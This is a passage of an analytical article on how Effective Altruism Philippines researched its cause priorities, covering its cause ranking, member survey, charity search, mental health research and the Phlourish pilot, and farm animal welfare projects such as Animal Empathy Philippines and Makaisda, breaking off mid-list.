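# How Effective Altruism Philippines Researched and Chose Its Cause Areas

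## Why EA Philippines studied local causes, and its first ranking

Effective Altruism Philippines (EA Philippines) is the Philippine branch of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Three volunteers founded it in November 2018. From 2020, its organisers tried to work out which problems Filipinos are best placed to work on, and how much these differ from the movement's priorities elsewhere. They called this local priorities research, and it included a ranking of causes and careers and studies of mental health, farm animal welfare and AI safety. In a separate project, members searched for effective local charities. Most of the evidence about this work comes from the group's own reports, and the organisers left several of the studies unfinished or unpublished.

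### Causes and how to compare them

Prioritisation is the first of four principles in *Syllabus Effective Altruism Philippines Introductory Fellowship* (2024), EA Philippines' reading course for newcomers. The course's reasoning is that money and time are limited, and some charities help 100 or 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Before choosing between charities, effective altruists choose between cause areas, meaning broad problems to work on. The movement's usual cause areas are global health and development, animal welfare (chiefly the welfare of farm animals), and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, mostly falls under longtermism. Many effective altruists add a fourth area, building the movement itself.

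To compare causes they apply three tests. Scale is the size of the problem, neglectedness is how little others are doing about it, and tractability (the syllabus has "solvability") is how much extra work would help. The tests fit together as a product:

good done per extra peso = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra peso)

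The first factor stands for scale, the second for tractability and the third for neglectedness, since an extra peso is a larger proportional increase where little has been spent. The formula also shows why a national group might reach its own answers. Scale is smaller within one country because the problem affects fewer people or animals. But tractability can be higher if residents can do things that outsiders cannot, and neglectedness can be higher if hardly anyone there works on the problem.

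### A small team on short grants

Kate Lupango, an accountant who also volunteered for an animal advocacy organisation, started EA Philippines in September 2018 with a Facebook page and a call for volunteers, according to Brian Tan's *EA Philippines' Strong Progress and Learnings in 2019* (2020). She formally founded the group that November with Tan, then a product designer, and Nastassja "Tanya" Quijano, who works in development policy.

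The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups around the world, funded the three founders from October 2020 to January 2022. Together they filled an average of 1.2 full-time posts, according to Tan's *EA Philippines' achievements during our Community Building Grant* (2022). The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grant-maker within the movement, then gave $89,350 for 2.32 full-time posts for a year, as EA Philippines reported in its review of 2022. The fund gave another $45,311 for 2.5 posts for six months, according to the group's next grant report (EA Philippines, 2023). The fund was short of money and declined to renew the grant in 2023, so the group's next co-directors, Sam Ackary and Zian Bonoan, had to raise their own salaries. Ackary later wrote on the crowdfunding site Manifund, in *Mapping the most neglected high impact opportunities in the Philippines* (2026), that they had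 raised about $43,700 in total.

Tan led the research and did most of it, starting in March 2020 as a volunteer whose only research experience was a couple of university papers.

### Why advice from abroad fitted poorly

The movement's main source of career advice, the non-profit 80,000 Hours, aimed its guidance "primarily at those who live in rich, English-speaking countries", as Tan noted in the *EA Philippines 2020 Annual Report* (2021). For most members of the Philippine group, its priority paths meant studying or working abroad. Few reached those paths through internships. In a talk to Spanish-speaking effective altruists, Tan could cite only a couple of successes, including a member who worked as a virtual assistant to a longtermist organisation. Tan wanted research that would improve the advice the founders gave in one-to-one conversations, and that they could eventually publish for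 Filipinos outside the group.

Money supplied the other reason. Groups in rich countries like to open with an argument for giving abroad: the same sum does about 100 times as much good for a very poor person as for the donor. The number follows from an assumption about income. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good. The value of an extra peso to a person with income *y* is then proportional to 1/*y*, and a small gift multiplies the value of the money by

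donor's income ÷ recipient's income.

If the recipient has a hundredth of the donor's income, a gift does 100 times as much good for the recipient as the money would do for the donor. Tan estimated this multiplier at about 5 for the Philippines.

For example, a donor in Manila might earn ₱50,000 a month and give ₱1,000 to someone who lives on ₱10,000 a month. The gift is 2% of the donor's monthly income and 10% of the recipient's, so the multiplier is 5. To reach a multiplier of 100, the donor would have to find someone living on ₱500 a month. A foreigner with the equivalent of ₱1 million a month could reach 100 by giving to the original recipient.

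The figure of 5 is uncertain. It comes from *Discussion notes on EA Philippines Q&A*, Eure's undated summary of a video of the talk, and Eure recorded no calculation behind it. It cannot hold for all Filipinos, since a well-paid professional in Manila has a far higher multiplier than a junior clerk. It also assumes that the value of income is logarithmic. If the value of an extra peso instead fell with the square of income, a fivefold income gap would give a multiplier of 25, and a hundredfold gap would give one of 10,000.

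A low multiplier also doesn't justify preferring local charities without a further premise, such as Tan's belief that Filipinos are better placed to raise money for them than for the movement's favourites overseas. The ₱1,000 does the recipient the same good whoever sends it, though a Filipino donor gives up more than a richer one would. A Filipino who gives to the very poor abroad still does several times more good than by keeping the money, and if people abroad are poorer than the poor at home, the money does more good abroad. But if donations are a less striking way for Filipinos to do good, careers matter more, and the existing advice was least useful to Filipinos on careers.

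### The 2020 spreadsheet

Tan gathered his first answers in a spreadsheet. In *Cause Prioritization and High-Impact Careers Research* (Tan, 2020), he set out to cover the most important problems Filipinos could help with and list organisations, roles and ideas for new charities alongside them. According to Eure, Tan took the causes that effective altruists already worked on and ranked them by whether the Philippines had a comparative advantage in each.

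A group has a comparative advantage in the work it does best relative to others, even if others do that work better. To take made-up numbers, suppose a British graduate could do 10 units of good in AI policy or 5 in farm animal welfare, while a Filipino graduate could do 2 in AI policy or 4 in farm animal welfare. The Briton does better at both, but together they do 14 units of good if the Briton works on AI policy and the Filipino on animal welfare, and only 7 if they swap. Difficulty getting visas, training and professional contacts might lower the Filipino's score in AI policy, while knowledge of local farms and officials might raise it in animal welfare.

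The calculation works only because the numbers already include how much each cause matters. Ranking causes by local fit alone leaves that out, and Filipinos could still do much less good in a cause that suits them well than in one that suits them badly. Tan based his conclusions largely on fit. He came to think that the group should concentrate on near-term causes because developing countries had their advantage there. He also thought that the Philippines and South America should probably give more weight to animal welfare than sub-Saharan Africa does, since human health and wellbeing fall further short in Africa. Both conclusions are reasonable starting points, but each needs an estimate of how much a Filipino could achieve in the cause.

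Tan regarded the spreadsheet as unfinished and shared it with only a few people for comment. In September 2022 he added a notice that nobody had updated it since 14 December 2020, so it predates the group's finished study of mental health, which came out in 2021. In an April 2023 review of its strengths and weaknesses, EA Philippines listed as a weakness its lack of thorough research on comparative advantage, the criterion Tan had used for his ranking.

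EA Malaysia published its own ranking in 2021. Its volunteer researchers each worked about two hours a week for eight months. They brainstormed 43 causes, cut them to 12 on first impressions and merged those into eight. Each researcher then read about every remaining cause for an hour and privately scored it on 12 weighted criteria, such as cost-effectiveness and the availability of talent. The group took the median scores, discussed the large disagreements and scored again. A table that adds up weighted scores like this is called a weighted factor model. Building the effective altruism community ranked first with 71.2%, followed by farmed land animals (70.8%), mental health (70.6%) and AI risks (65.1%).

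The top three causes scored too close together for their order to mean much, and the volunteers estimated a 90% chance that at least one of the eight would drop out after another 40 hours of work. They published an outline of their method and the final scores, but not the reading or arguments behind each score, and they warned that outsiders might find the analysis hard to check. In a comment on it, Tan acknowledged that the Malaysian process was more structured than his own and that his group had not collected independent ratings. He was also surprised that health and development in the poorest parts of Malaysia was not on the list.

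The Malaysian volunteers came to doubt that a group should start without an existing list of causes. Their lead author eventually advised national groups to test the causes the movement already recommends against local conditions, which is close to what Tan had done. Ackary objects that a list from abroad may omit problems that matter greatly in the Philippines, and suspects that Filipinos are already drawn to the areas of politics, governance, education and corruption. Starting from the global list suits a part-time team, but it only helps Filipinos choose among causes that others have picked.

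### What members preferred

In November 2020 the founders also surveyed their members, and EA Philippines published a summary in its *2020 Community & Impact Survey Report* (2021). Most of the 34 responses came from a group of 58 people whom the founders had identified as sufficiently engaged and had mostly followed up with by email or private message.

| Place | Causes the global movement should prioritise | Causes members planned to donate to, work on or volunteer for |
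|---|---|---|
| 1 | Climate change (71%) | Global health |
| 2 | Global health and development; improving rationality and decision-making (tied) | Climate change |
| 3 | – | Mental health |
| 4 | Mental health | – |

AI risk is absent from these top places, and the summary gives no percentage for it. Farm animal welfare is absent too.

The 71% represents about 24 of the 34 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this was a sample of the keenest members, with a median age of 22. Most were also new to effective altruism (79% had first heard of it in 2019 or 2020), which may help explain the enthusiasm for climate change. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, based on a worldwide survey, found that people more involved in the movement tended to favour climate change and global poverty less and longtermist causes more,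 although the analysts warned against reading too much into the pattern.

The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not have fixed, was that members' votes don't measure how large a problem is, how much money already goes to it or what an extra worker would achieve. Members can report what they care about and intend to do, which is useful for planning events or finding volunteers. The ranking question was also about what the global movement should prioritise, so even well-informed answers would not have shown what Filipinos in particular should do. The founders had influenced the answers too, since 68% of respondents said that the national group or its first student chapter had changed their view of causes slightly or significantly.

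### The choice of focus causes

By 2022 the founders had chosen three focus causes: farm animal welfare, health and development, and mental health. Climate change, which members had voted their first choice, was not included. The founders gave the three causes more attention than groups abroad did. Tan said they were causes to which Filipinos could contribute more, and counted their selection among the most important results of the research, along with the decision to support single-cause projects such as the farm animal group Animal Empathy Philippines. The focus causes shaped the group's career advice, communications and introductory course reading lists. The group still covered longtermism and movement building occasionally, and the organisers continued to help members who were interested in them.

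It is hard to tell how much the ranking influenced the choice of causes. Lupango had come to the movement through animal advocacy and Quijano worked in development, so the founders might well have chosen two of the three causes without it. EA Malaysia also gave high marks to farm animals and mental health, but this supports the ranking only a little, since volunteers from the same movement produced both lists.

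When the Centre for Effective Altruism awarded its grant in 2020, Tan planned to spend 30% of the team's time on research into causes and careers. Local priorities research ended up taking 15%. With 1.2 full-time posts over fifteen and a half months, that was about seven hours a week, or nearly 500 hours in total, which included supervising student interns who wrote on mental health and AI safety as well as choosing causes. Tan rated the work's impact 4 out of 5, on a scale where 4 meant medium impact and 2.5 meant none. None of the group's six areas of work scored lower. Career advising and the incubation of new projects each got 4.5, and support for student groups got 5.

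## Health: the search for effective charities and the mental health research

Most members of EA Philippines preferred giving within the country to giving abroad, and people often asked the founders which Philippine charities were most effective. The founders had no good answer because no organisation in the country compared charities by what they achieved, and many charities did not measure their own results. In June 2020, Quijano and Tan started looking for an answer with three volunteers, two of whom had non-profit experience.

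### The search for effective charities

Sanjay Joshi, co-founder of the British charity evaluator SoGive, trained the team in SoGive's method, which is to work out what a charity's intervention costs and what the beneficiaries get for the money. Suppose a charity spends ₱1 million on glasses for 2,000 children, 500 of whom would have got glasses anyway. It spends ₱500 per pair, but about ₱667 for each child who would otherwise have gone without. Even this simple calculation requires accounts for the individual programme, a count of recipients and some idea of what would have happened without the charity.

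When EA Philippines asked other effective altruists for feedback in late 2020, it explained that its team could not get reliable figures on the charities' programmes or finances. Some of the charities also worked on policy or trained local governments, and the effects of that work are hard to estimate even with good records. If a law passes after a campaign, an evaluator has to judge how much the campaign contributed and how well officials will enforce the law.

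So the team looked for charities with Philippine operations that others had already vetted. It considered those that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, or The Life You Can Save, which promotes effective giving, had analysed or recommended. It also considered those with grants from Open Philanthropy or EA Funds, two funders close to the movement. The list had a top recommendation, some "standout charities" without a full cost-effectiveness analysis, and a third group with weaker evidence or no need for more money. By then the team had spent about 40 hours on research and 10 on interviews.

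This was a sensible use of 50 hours, but it answered a different question. The list left out purely local organisations that did similar work, so it could not show whether any of them did better than those listed. One commenter suggested adapting GiveWell's models, for example by putting Philippine infection rates into its deworming model. The team replied that it would first need more data from the charities and more capable volunteers. The same commenter doubted that Oxfam belonged on the list because its work was so broad, and the team admitted that it had found no evaluation of Oxfam's Philippine programme.

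The top recommendation was Vitamin Angels, which supports vitamin A supplements for young children. The team chose it on the grounds that GiveWell had found this work in the Philippines twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. But GiveWell's (2020) estimate was a rough one for three programmes together (vitamin A, deworming and supplements for pregnant women) across Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam. GiveWell also judged vitamin A less cost-effective in Indonesia and the Philippines than in Africa, because fewer young children die there. The result depends heavily on the death rate. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl* (2024), an analysis of a vitamin A grant, estimates that about 1% of unsupplemented children in Guinea die each year and that the vitamin cuts their death rate by 5%, or roughly one death averted for every 2,000 children. If the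 death rate were half as high, averting one death would take supplements for roughly 4,000 children.

GiveWell also gave Vitamin Angels only $25,000 in that grant round. It gave $250,000 to IPEN, which campaigns for limits on lead in paint, although it was very unsure of its estimate for IPEN. The Philippine team's first choice was the charity with a GiveWell figure, but GiveWell had preferred policy work that was harder to measure.

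The comparison with GiveDirectly has since reversed. In *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), GiveWell raised its cost-effectiveness estimate for GiveDirectly's main programme to three to four times the earlier figure, mainly because of evidence that the cash also benefits neighbouring households and improves health. GiveWell kept a benchmark close to the old value of cash, so past scores remain roughly comparable. On that scale, Vitamin Angels' old score is 2, GiveDirectly's is now 3 to 4, and the minimum for a new grant has been 6 since May 2026, according to GiveWell. If the old score still held, Vitamin Angels would do between half and two-thirds as much good per peso as GiveDirectly.

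It may not hold, because GiveWell now expects vitamin A to reduce child deaths by 1% to 11% in the places it models, compared with 19% in the original trials. GiveWell still rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times the benchmark because it can choose places where the vitamin helps most. Also, GiveDirectly's programme runs only in Africa. Donors who want to give in the Philippines need to know how Vitamin Angels compares with other charities there, which the team had been unable to find out.

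The team also worried that the list would make effective altruism look like a movement about global health and donations, and hide its interest in longtermism and careers. This worry was reasonable, since the group's founders thought careers mattered more for Filipinos. The team finished most of the list by March 2021 but was not confident enough to publicise it widely, so it shared the list with members, approached some donors privately and ran a short public campaign for Vitamin Angels. Tan could trace only two donors to the campaign, one person and one organisation, and both gave small amounts.

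### How big and how neglected is mental health?

The group's research on mental health went further. In March 2021 it published a problem profile, a report on how large and neglected a problem is and what can be done about it. Gabriel and Apellido, two third-year psychology students at Ateneo de Manila University, wrote the profile under Tan's supervision. They measured the problem in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Mental disorders caused more than 2 million DALYs in the Philippines, nearly half of them from anxiety and depression. The students also put the number of cases of mental disorder and self-harm in 2019 at 15 million, or about one for every seven people.

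To judge neglectedness, they looked at staff, hospital beds and government funding. The Philippines had two to three mental health workers per 100,000 people, against a global median of nine, and ranked 90th of 131 countries for mental hospital beds per person. Other sources support the staffing figure. *Philippines*, a country profile in the World Health Organization's 2017 mental health atlas, lists 2.02 workers per 100,000. *Navigating the Philippine mental health system for the nation's youth* reports about 500 psychiatrists and 1,600 psychologists in 2022 for more than 110 million people, or 1.9 per 100,000 combined.

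The budget figures are less reliable. Gabriel and Apellido reported that mental health's share of the health budget rose from 0.002% in 2018 to about 2.8% in 2019, a 1,400-fold increase, and suggested that the Mental Health Act of 2018 might explain it. The starting figure is almost certainly wrong. WHO put the share at 0.22%, about a hundred times higher, and mental health spending at ₱12.19 per person, or ₱1.24 billion for a population of 102 million. If that were 0.002% of the health budget, the whole budget would be ₱62 trillion. The entire economy produced only about ₱17 trillion in 2019, judging by the costs in WHO's *Prevention and management of mental health conditions in the Philippines* (2021). The error may be a misplaced percentage sign, since 0.22% written as a decimal is 0.0022.

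From 0.22%, the increase would be about 13-fold, and even that is doubtful. *Mental health services in the Philippines* (Lally, Tully and Samaniego, 2019) gives a share of 3–5%, taken from a 2006 report. The *Training Module on the Right to Mental Health for Local Health Leaders* gives 2.65%, with most of the money going to mental hospitals. These estimates may well count different kinds of spending. They all show a small share, but give no reason to believe that it rose suddenly. The mistake matters because a real 1,400-fold increase would have made mental health a much less neglected cause.

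Gabriel and Apellido did not try to measure tractability, but recommended that others study how well existing programmes worked. The same year, WHO estimated what the Philippines would gain over ten years for each peso spent on treatment or prevention, counting both higher productivity and the value of better health. Treating depression would return ₱5.3 per peso, treating anxiety ₱2.4, prevention programmes for all pupils in schools ₱2.0, and treating psychosis ₱0.5. Counting productivity favours conditions from which people can return to work. Still, the tenfold gap between depression and psychosis suggests that "mental health" is too broad to rank as a single cause, and that the choice of programme could matter more than the choice of cause.

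### From 56 ideas to four

In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund gave the group $11,000 for its next project, which was to find the best ideas for new mental health charities. The grant covered 1.2 full-time posts for eight months. Tan thought that without the student profile the group would probably not have won the grant, or would have done the work less well. The project's leaders were Shen Javier, a statistics student who had founded one of the student chapters, and AJ Sunglao, a psychologist. Javier and Tan had just completed a research course at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that researches charity ideas and trains people to found them. They hoped to find one or two ideas that Charity Entrepreneurship would help to launch.

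The team concentrated on children and adolescents because mental disorders often start early and last. Javier, Muñoz and colleagues cited a study of people with a disorder at age 26, three-quarters of whom had first qualified for a diagnosis by 18. They mainly considered psychological and social programmes, partly because these matched their training and partly because they expected drug treatment, policy work and better data collection to attract less interest in the Philippines. These are good reasons for a small team to narrow its search, but they don't show that the excluded options would do less good. WHO's high return for depression, for instance, came from a package that could include psychiatric treatment.

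EA Philippines described the selection in phases:

1. **Preparation (two weeks).** The team designed the process, consulted mental health professionals and practised the methods.
2. **Gathering ideas (two and a half weeks).** It collected 56 ideas from Charity Entrepreneurship and the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies wellbeing, and found 229 studies in a systematic search.
3. **First cuts (two weeks).** It grouped this material into 30 clusters and cut them to ten with a weighted factor model, in which each researcher scored a different criterion.
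4. **Short reports (eight weeks).** It spent 10–15 hours on each of eight clusters, examining the evidence and the steps by which a programme was supposed to work. The researchers scored the options separately and averaged the results. They then estimated the cost-effectiveness of the top five and ranked them again to pick three.
5. **Deep reports (13 weeks).** It spent about 80 hours on each of these three and on guided self-help, interviewing experts and working out how a charity could run the programme in the Philippines.

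This process was much more careful than Tan's 2020 spreadsheet, and its fourth phase included the independent ratings that the spreadsheet had lacked. The early cuts were less reliable, because one researcher's misjudgement on a criterion could eliminate a good idea before anyone had estimated its cost.

The final four ideas had these estimated costs:

| Idea | How it works | Estimated cost | What the scale measures |
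|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help workbooks, ages 6–18 | Children work through exercises, with weekly help from lay counsellors if needed | $2.67 per point on the WHO-5 | Wellbeing |
| Psychoeducation in schools | Trained teachers give weekly lessons on coping and social skills | $85.93 per point on the GSES | Belief in one's ability to cope |
| Game-based self-help app, ages 12–19 | Adolescents learn techniques from therapy through a game | $69.47 per point on the SWEMWBS, or $36.89 per point off the CDS-R | Wellbeing; depression |
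| Youth-led support, ages 13–18 | Student leaders and youth council members learn basic counselling and psychological first aid | $105 per point on the SWLS | Satisfaction with life |

Workbooks look 32 times as cost-effective as lessons in schools, but a point on one scale is not worth the same as a point on another. A commenter asked the team to convert the results into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The conversion is

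cost per standard deviation = cost per point × number of points in a standard deviation.

If a standard deviation were 20 points on the WHO-5 and 5 points on the GSES, workbooks would cost about $53 per standard deviation and school lessons about $430, so the cost gap would shrink from 32-fold to eightfold. The ideas would still not be fully comparable, because someone would have to judge how much confidence in coping is worth relative to wellbeing, and how long each gain lasts.

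The team replied that it had no converted results, though most of the studies it used reported them, and that it had thought the original scales showed the effect on each outcome more clearly. When a second commenter asked about healthy years of life, the team said few studies used such measures and it lacked the expertise to convert the others. Without a common unit, the team also could not test whether a mental health charity would do more good than vitamin A supplements, or whether mental health deserved to be one of the group's focus causes.

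### Guided self-help in practice

Two charities went on to use guided self-help. Javier co-founded Kaya Guides in 2022 through Charity Entrepreneurship's programme to offer it to young people in India. In 2023 he founded Phlourish to offer it to Filipino adolescents, together with Rochelle Bata, who had volunteered on the charity search, and a third member of the Philippine community.

It is unclear how much the research project contributed to either charity. On an early web page, Phlourish credited the project with identifying guided self-help as one of four promising ideas, but also cited a favourable 2020 estimate by Charity Entrepreneurship. Ateneo de Manila University's *Phlourish*, a profile of the charity, traces the idea to Charity Entrepreneurship alone. The 2020 estimate predates the project, so the project probably contributed mainly by adapting the idea to the Philippines and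 preparing Javier to act on it.

Phlourish's workbook has five chapters, on understanding mental health, self-compassion, managing emotions, healthy relationships and when to seek help. Adolescents read a section a week and discuss it one-to-one with a mentor trained by Phlourish who is not a mental health professional. The design makes sense in a country with so few professionals, as long as the mentors can refer serious cases to someone qualified.

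In 2024 Phlourish tested the programme with 198 adolescents in eight areas. It reported that the programme cost $19.76 per participant and that those who completed it gained an average of 2.37 points on a life-satisfaction scale from 5 to 35. Phlourish divided the cost by the gain to get about $8.39 per point.

That calculation mixes two groups, because the cost is per participant and the gain is per completer. Phlourish also reported that 31 people, or 47.7% of completers, had moved up at least one category of life satisfaction, which implies that only about 65 people completed the programme. The total cost was 198 × $19.76, or about $3,900, while the completers' total gain was 65 × 2.37, or about 154 points. The true cost per point depends on what happened to the other 133 participants:

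| Average gain among the 133 who did not finish | Cost per point |
|---|---|
| The same as completers (2.37 points) | about $8 |
| Half as much | about $13 |
| None | about $25 |

Some non-completers may have benefited from the chapters they read, but they probably gained less than those who finished, so $8.39 is best read as a lower limit. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that guided self-help cost $20 per point for a gain that lasts a year. If the non-completers gained nothing and the completers' gains faded after six months, the pilot's equivalent figure would be about $50.

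Another problem is that Phlourish compared the completers' scores before and after the programme and reported no control group. The average improvement was statistically significant and of medium size (0.46 standard deviations), but the workbook may not have caused it. Adolescents may join when they feel unusually low and recover anyway, and those who feel better may be more likely to finish. A randomised Philippine trial, *The development and pilot evaluation of a mental health mobile app* (2022), had a similar problem. One group used an app and the other a workbook, and wellbeing improved in both. Without a group that received neither, the trial could not show whether both products worked or people would have improved without them.

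The gains were also concentrated in a small group. Phlourish reported that 91.7% of those who began "slightly dissatisfied" and 92.3% of those who began "slightly satisfied" moved up a category. Because only 31 people improved, these percentages must mean 11 of 12 people and 12 of 13, which leaves eight improvers among the other 40 completers. The programme might suit people near the middle of the scale best, but 25 people are too few to establish this.

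Phlourish has openly acknowledged its mistakes. It did not measure anxiety or depression in the pilot, partly because experts had warned of stigma and self-diagnosis, but it later decided that it should have. This left a gap in the evidence, since the original proposal was for workbooks to reduce anxiety and depression. Phlourish also began without partner organisations to which it could refer participants in difficulty, and it struggled to arrange a referral in one area.

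Phlourish aimed to reach 3,000 users in 2025 and had reached 710 by mid-July, at a cost of about ₱1,000 ($17.50) each. Many teenagers thought they did not need a preventive programme, and some parents worried about stigma. Phlourish reported early improvements in life satisfaction, anxiety and depression among the new users, but gave no figures and promised a full report after the end of the year. It also planned to pilot group workshops and text messages for parents, and began offering other organisations small grants and training to run the workbook programme, for which about 30 applied. If Phlourish cannot train them all at once, it could draw lots to decide which organisations start first and use the adolescents still waiting as a control group.

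## Farm animal welfare: an unfinished study and the organisations that followed

EA Philippines never finished its research on farm animals. The founders made farm animal welfare a focus cause anyway, and members helped start two projects for animals in 2021.

### The comparison with Africa

In Eure's notes, Tan's case for giving animals more weight than in sub-Saharan Africa rests on Africa's worse human health. Health work should therefore do less good per peso in the Philippines, and animal welfare looks better by comparison. GiveWell's finding that vitamin A prevents fewer deaths in the Philippines than in Africa fits this premise. The argument concerns a ratio:

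relative case for animals = good done per peso for animals ÷ good done per peso for human health

Because health is worse in Africa, health spending does more good there, so the ratio of good done by animal spending to good done by health spending is higher in the Philippines if animal spending does equal good in both places. In a made-up example, a sum spent on health does 10 units of good in Africa and 5 in the Philippines, and the same sum spent on animals does 3 in either place. The ratio is 0.3 in Africa and 0.6 in the Philippines, as Tan's argument implies, but health spending still does more good than animal spending in both places. If Philippine animals were harder to help and the sum did them only 1 unit of good, the ratio there would be 0.2, lower than in Africa.

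The argument also applies better to careers than to donations, since a donor in Manila can get the 10 units by giving to an African health charity. To fill in the top number, someone has to count the animals, find out what it costs to improve their lives, and judge how much a chicken's or fish's suffering matters compared with a person's.

### How many animals, and how hard to help?

Fletcher's *How to improve fish welfare in the Philippines?* puts annual production at an estimated 822 million to 1.6 billion milkfish and 334 million to 1.06 billion tilapia, or roughly 10 to 24 fish for every Filipino. Philippine aquaculture production more than quintupled between 1980 and 2018, according to Fish Welfare Initiative's *Fish Welfare Scoping Report*, and in 2017 the industry was the seventh largest in the world.

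DOST-PCAARRD, the government's research council for agriculture and aquatic resources, reports complaints of low oxygen in milkfish ponds. It also links worsening water quality to costly fish kills in 2018 and 2019, which led to a fishing moratorium in several towns in Pangasinan province.

It is less clear that advocates can do much about this. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Fish Welfare Initiative* (2022), a charity review, ranks 60 countries using an index by the advocacy group Mercy For Animals, and adds its own count of organisations:

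| Country | Rank for scale | Rank for tractability | People per farm animal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 44 | 39.2 million |
| India | 2 | 57 | 31 million |
| Philippines | 10 | 55 | 22.2 million |

The Philippines ranked tenth for scale but scored only 5.7, against 55.5 for India and 100 for China. It had more organisations for its population than either, but at one per 22.2 million people, that was still only about five. The low rank for tractability is the hardest figure to reconcile with Tan's argument. Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity for farmed fish, was more hopeful after screening 26 countries on criteria such as the ease of starting an organisation and of influencing local governments. Faunalytics' *Fish Welfare* reports that the Philippines was one of six that looked promising.

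A low rank on the index, which compares countries, doesn't rule out individual Filipinos having a comparative advantage in this work. A Filipino who can talk to local farmers and officials may still do more for animals at home than anywhere else. But if animals in the Philippines are hard to help, the case for choosing them over patients there is weaker. Eure recorded no figures from Tan on animals in either region.

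### Interviews, an event and a course

A problem profile might have supplied some of these numbers. The group started one, interviewing people who worked on farm animal welfare in the Philippines and doing some further research, but never completed it. Tan still considered the work useful because it put the organisers in touch with professionals in the field.

The group's other activities were educational. In May 2021, about 50 people attended a two-hour online event on improving the welfare of locally farmed chickens, well above the group's average of 28. From July to September, the group ran a nine-week course on effective animal advocacy. Tan reported that 17 of the 23 people accepted had completed it, while one of the group's members had earlier reported 14. Both gave an average score of 8.67 for how likely participants were to recommend the course. The turnout was good evidence of interest,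 but the organisers still had no estimate of which animals Filipinos could help most cheaply.

Fish Welfare Initiative's experience suggests that a longer study might not have helped much. The charity spent about a year on desk research into which species, country, improvement and method to choose, and later concluded that it could have taken half the time. The answers depended on one another, and its founders had no experience of fish farming. It now recommends spending a few months on research and a few more on visits, then hiring someone local to try things out. This is a good reason to keep a profile short, but a weaker one for skipping it, since a team that learns by trying still has to decide what to measure.

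### Animal Empathy Philippines

Three members, Ging Geronimo, Kate Lupango and Janaisa Baril, founded Animal Empathy Philippines (AEP) after the course. Geronimo had worked in communications at the government's economic planning agency, and Baril had taken the course. The EA Animal Welfare Fund gave them $64,000 to fund 1.53 full-time posts for a year, and they launched AEP in December 2021. They wanted to build a community of advocates, supply candidates to animal welfare organisations and bring local organisations into a coalition.

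In *Introducing Animal Empathy Philippines*, Geronimo counted four organisations working on farm animal welfare in the country. The founders met three of these possible employers and learned that a lack of good candidates was the main obstacle to starting or expanding programmes. From this, they concluded that they could help animals most by building a community.

The interviews are decent evidence that the organisations wanted staff. The conclusion goes further than the interviews support, because four organisations can hire only a limited number of people, and students who finish a short course may lack the experience employers want. AEP also planned for one or two volunteers to write a new problem profile in 2022, covering scale, neglectedness and tractability. EA Philippines' review of that year does not mention one.

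It does mention a study of alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and seafood, such as plant-based products and meat grown from cells). AEP incubated the study in 2022 with another grant from the Animal Welfare Fund. According to EA Philippines, the five researchers included Giana Nuncio, who developed products for a plant-based meat company, and Pierce Manlangit, whose master's thesis was on growing fish cells. In 2023, Manlangit and fellow researcher Carmel Pascual won a six-month grant to promote alternative protein research among Philippine scientists.

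In its 2023 review of strengths and weaknesses, the group listed two obstacles to animal work. One was that animal farming was the main source of income for most rural Filipinos. The other was that animal products were part of Filipino culture and people preferred fresh food to frozen.

The claim about incomes is probably too strong. In the same review, EA Philippines quoted figures from the data company Statista showing that fishing and aquaculture made up 12.6% of the value added in agriculture, livestock 10.1%, and poultry and eggs 9.9%, which is just under a third in total. Value added isn't household income, but these shares make it doubtful that most rural families live mainly off animals. Still, many would lose money if people bought less meat. Both obstacles matter more for alternative proteins than for better conditions for farmed animals, since people can keep eating fish raised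 in cleaner ponds. Better conditions may raise farmers' costs, but they can also save money if fewer animals die.

AEP has grown quickly, and all three founders were working for it full-time by the end of 2022. Longterm Wiki's grants database entry *Funding for 1 year to expand movement-building, launch accountability efforts* lists awards to AEP of $200,000 in June 2023, $97,000 in October 2024 and $231,000 in April 2025. Together with the first grant, these total at least $592,000. The 2025 award was more than twice what EA Philippines received for all of 2022. The 2024 grant was partly for work with companies and government, and the introduction to an interview, *Kate Lupango on Animal Empathy Philippines*, describes AEP as an adviser to governments, companies and other animal organisations.

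There is much less evidence of results. In its summary of the year to March 2025, EA Philippines credited AEP with "increased engagement in policy and academic spaces", but did not name any new rule or company pledge, or say how many animals had been helped. The April 2025 grant suggests AEP was still active then, but it is unclear what it has achieved in 2026.

In 2022 Tan warned that most projects the group had helped start were not yet improving the lives of people or animals cost-effectively, and might never do so. A fair test of an organisation that trains advocates would be how many of its trainees took jobs that would otherwise have gone unfilled or to weaker candidates, and what those trainees then changed for animals.

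### Makaisda

The group's other animal project worked directly with fish farmers. Fish Welfare Initiative, which launched in 2019 through Charity Entrepreneurship, works mainly in India but also studied Philippine farms. Because of Covid restrictions, its team could visit only 13 tilapia and milkfish farms. Farmers lacked equipment to monitor their water and had little access to training or vets. All 13 farms killed their fish by suffocating them in ice slurry without stunning them first.

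All 13 farmers also said they were open to working on fish welfare. That was encouraging, but saying so in an interview did not commit them to any changes. The study's lead author, Ethel Wagas, expected farmers' willingness to depend on how the changes affected their costs, and argued that buyers would first have to want fish from better farms.

Fish Welfare Initiative was too busy in India to follow up, so it looked for Filipinos who could. In March 2021 two part-time interns, both from the EA Philippines community, started Makaisda as its Philippine project. Tan designed the logo, joined about four planning calls and commented on documents. He thought the project might not have started without one of the interns, who would not have joined the charity if not for EA Philippines. By early 2022 Fish Welfare Initiative had interviewed about 20 Philippine farmers, met about five possible partner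 organisations and held two webinars. It then hired one of the interns, Chiawen Chiang, to manage Makaisda at three-quarters time.

Animal Charity Evaluators gave the Philippine programme 4 out of 5 for cost-effectiveness, on the basis of two achievements:

- a six-month project of seminars, field research and community forums for farmers, which cost $40,754
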